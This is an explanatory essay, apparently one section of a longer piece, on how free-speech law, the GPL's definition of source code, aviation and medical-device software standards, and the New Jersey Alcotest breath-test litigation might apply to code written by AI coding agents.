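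A second ruling, *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000), still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas about programming. The code's function matters later, when a court weighs a restriction against the government's reasons for it.

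In February 2026 another appeals court took a narrower view. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, had challenged a New Jersey law against giving such files to people without a manufacturer's licence. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) rejected the comparison with music, because a score has no purely functional use and code often does. She wrote that building purely functional code may be no more expressive than building a car engine. Under the ruling, courts should ask what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates, if anything. The company lost because its complaint didn't contain enough facts to answer these questions, and the court never decided whether the company's files were expressive. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme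 Court whether code that communicates needs any further sign of expressiveness. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) lists New Jersey's opposition, filed on 25 November, but no decision yet on whether to hear the case.

None of these cases was about AI-written code. Suppose a coding agent writes lateFee, a compiler translates it, and nobody looks at it. The function has a very weak claim to be speech under Krause's test, because nobody is using it to tell another person anything. Fletcher's reasoning leads to the same result, because it rested on evidence of how cryptographers used code. Martin's reasoning is broader and might cover any source code that a programmer could read, even if none has. But if a professor published an agent's encryption program to explain a method, the professor would be communicating with readers, and it should matter little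 who wrote the code. A person's prompt to the agent also has a better claim to be speech than unread code does, because it is in the person's own words.

Under free-speech law, code therefore counts as speech only if people use it to communicate, whatever the evidence about how it behaves. A proof that lateFee charges the right amount would not make the code speech. If courts follow Krause, governments will find it easier to restrict code that only machines read. They can already use export controls, as the US government did against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

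### Licences and the preferred form for changes

The GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel and much other free software, lets anyone change and share a program. In return, whoever distributes the program as a binary must also make the source code available. The licence defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". A company can't meet this condition by releasing a copy of its code with the helpful names stripped out, because its own programmers would not choose to work on that version.

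The preferred form doesn't have to be what the compiler reads. For one of Knuth's literate programs, it would be the WEB file he edited, not the Pascal that TANGLE produced from it.

This reasoning could extend to prompts. If a team asks an agent to change existing code, the agent still modifies the code, and the prompt is more like a request to a colleague. If the team instead edits a specification and regenerates the whole program each time, the specification could well count as the source. But someone who received only the specification might generate a program that charges slightly different fees. Version 3 of the licence also requires distributors to supply whatever else people need to generate and modify the program, such as scripts, except for general-purpose tools that the distributor used unmodified. A commercial AI model would probably fall under that exception, so the recipient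 could be left with a specification and no way to reproduce the program. A distributor who wanted to respect the licence's purpose would supply both the specification and the generated code.

A team that had an AI model edit only the binary could argue that the binary was its preferred form. The team might satisfy the definition while giving recipients nothing they could read. The licence protects people's ability to change a program, and its definition of source mentions neither readability nor correct behaviour. In 1991, when version 2 of the licence already contained this definition, people could nearly always read any form of a program that they could change.

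The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of what a model produces. If nobody holds the copyright in agent-written code, other people may be able to copy it without accepting any licence.

### Aircraft and medical devices

Most airliner software follows DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one way to show that software is safe enough to fly. The standard requires more work when a failure could do more harm, from Level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety, to Level A, where it could be catastrophic.

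At Level A, engineers derive high-level software requirements from what the aircraft needs. From these they derive low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They record which requirement each piece of code implements, and which code implements each requirement. This two-way traceability lets them find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for, such as a secret exception in the billing program.

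Engineers also derive their tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests have exercised. At Level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the late fee applies only if a bill is more than 30 days overdue and the customer has not disputed it. Three tests are enough:

| More than 30 days overdue | Undisputed | Fee |
|---|---|---|
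| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

The first two rows differ only in the number of days, and the first and third differ only in the dispute. For a decision with n independent conditions, engineers need at least n + 1 tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible combinations when n is large. A secret exception would also show up as untested code, because no test based on a requirement would trigger it.

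The standard also calls for reviews or analyses of the source code, for example to confirm that it matches the low-level requirements. Engineers can use a tool for this work, but if they don't check its output, they must first qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that it works correctly. The requirements are strictest for a tool that could put an error into the aircraft's software, such as one that generates code from a diagram, and less strict for one that could only miss an error. If a code generator is suitably qualified, engineers can skip some checks on the code it generates. A supplement to the standard, DO-333, also lets them use formal proofs in place of some evidence from reviews and tests.

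A coding agent would be very hard to qualify as a code generator in this way, because nobody can state exactly which program it should produce from an ordinary prompt. But a manufacturer doesn't have to qualify the agent if it verifies everything the agent writes, as it would verify a programmer's work. The standard therefore requires strong evidence rather than a human reader for every line. Besides evidence of how the code behaves, somebody must account for why each part of it is there. Agents might even be well suited to traceability, since they can quickly link requirements to code, provided that someone checks that the links are true.

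IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, leaves manufacturers more freedom. It sorts software into three classes by the harm it could cause. For the two higher classes, manufacturers must set criteria for accepting each unit of code and verify that the unit meets them. For the highest class, these criteria must cover matters such as memory overflows and fault handling, where relevant. The manufacturer chooses the verification method, which might be a review, a test or an automatic analysis.

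The standard has a category called "software of unknown provenance" for software whose development the manufacturer cannot vouch for, including ready-made components and older code without adequate records. A manufacturer can use such a component without reading it, but for the higher classes must state what the component has to do, test it as part of the system, and consider how its known faults could harm a patient. Medical regulators therefore already accept some unread code. But a company can't simply put new agent-written code in this category, because the code is not a ready-made product and the company could have kept records of how the agent wrote it.

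Recent guidance on medical devices and aviation focuses on AI inside the product. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 covers devices that contain an AI model, and the European aviation regulator's proposal of November 2025 covers the trustworthiness of AI used in aviation. If an AI agent writes ordinary code for a pump or an autopilot but is not part of the finished product, the older software standards still apply to that code.

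### A breath test in court

In New Jersey, a blood alcohol level of 0.08% is enough to convict a driver. By 2008, police in 17 of the state's 21 counties measured it with a breath-testing machine, the Alcotest 7110. Twenty defendants challenged its results, and the manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to disclose the source code under any circumstances. A retired judge heard evidence for four months without seeing the code and found the machine generally reliable. The state's Supreme Court then sent the case back so that the defendants could have the code examined. Each side chose a software company, and the two companies reached different conclusions (Hoens, 2008, *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*).

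Draeger's own expert found the most serious fault. The machine takes two readings from each breath, one with infrared light and one with a fuel cell, in which alcohol produces an electric current. It normally tests two breaths, and takes a third only if the first two differ too much. It should then report the lowest of the six readings, but the programmer had reserved space for only four. If the fuel-cell reading from the second breath was the lowest, the machine left it out and reported the next lowest. A driver whose lowest reading was 0.079% could therefore get a result of 0.081%, which is over the limit. Tests with a solution of known strength could easily miss this, because the first two samples normally match and the machine doesn't take a third.

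The printouts listed all six readings correctly, so the court ordered the state to recalculate the results instead of throwing them out. The state had to use a formula from Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer, who had admitted making the mistake.

Neither of the independent reviews of the code noticed that the software compensates for ageing fuel cells, which read too low. Shaffer mentioned this near the end of his testimony. The software can raise the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading, so if the infrared reading is 0.100% and the fuel-cell reading is 0.092%, the fuel-cell result could become 0.094%. This undermined Draeger's claim that the two measurements were independent. The court accepted the adjustment, partly because the machine had measured known solutions correctly, but ordered the state to recalibrate the machines every six months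 instead of every year.

The defendants also complained that the code followed no recognised design standard. Hoens found their remaining objections stylistic or theoretical and declined to require such a standard. The court asked whether the machine behaved in a scientifically reliable way and did not require its code to be readable. But the defendants could not properly challenge the state's evidence until somebody had inspected the code. Inspection mattered more because the court did not treat the printout as testimony from a witness, whom a defendant would have had a right to confront.

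If a coding agent had written the Alcotest's software, Draeger could have produced the prompts and a record of the agent's work, but perhaps nobody like Shaffer who could be questioned and knew why the software adjusted the readings. But AI models could make it much cheaper for a defendant to have the code examined, as long as the manufacturer discloses it. The court's conditions for future versions would be awkward for a company whose agents change its code every day, because only the manufacturer may revise the software, every printout must show the version number, and the state must give the public detailed notice of each revision.

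Even perfect code would not have made every result reliable. In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court considered Alcotest machines that the police had calibrated without checking the test solution's temperature with a properly certified thermometer. That omission undermined the results.

New Jersey has since moved to a newer machine, the Alcotest 9510, and its Supreme Court agreed to consider a challenge to that one too. The court dismissed the case in December 2025 (Blee, 2025, *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters*). The defendant had withdrawn her motion, according to *NJ Attorney General Memo to Prosecutors on Documents to always be provided* (Hilton, 2026). Prosecutions that rely on the newer machine could go ahead, although the case ended without the kind of ruling on reliability that the older machine received.
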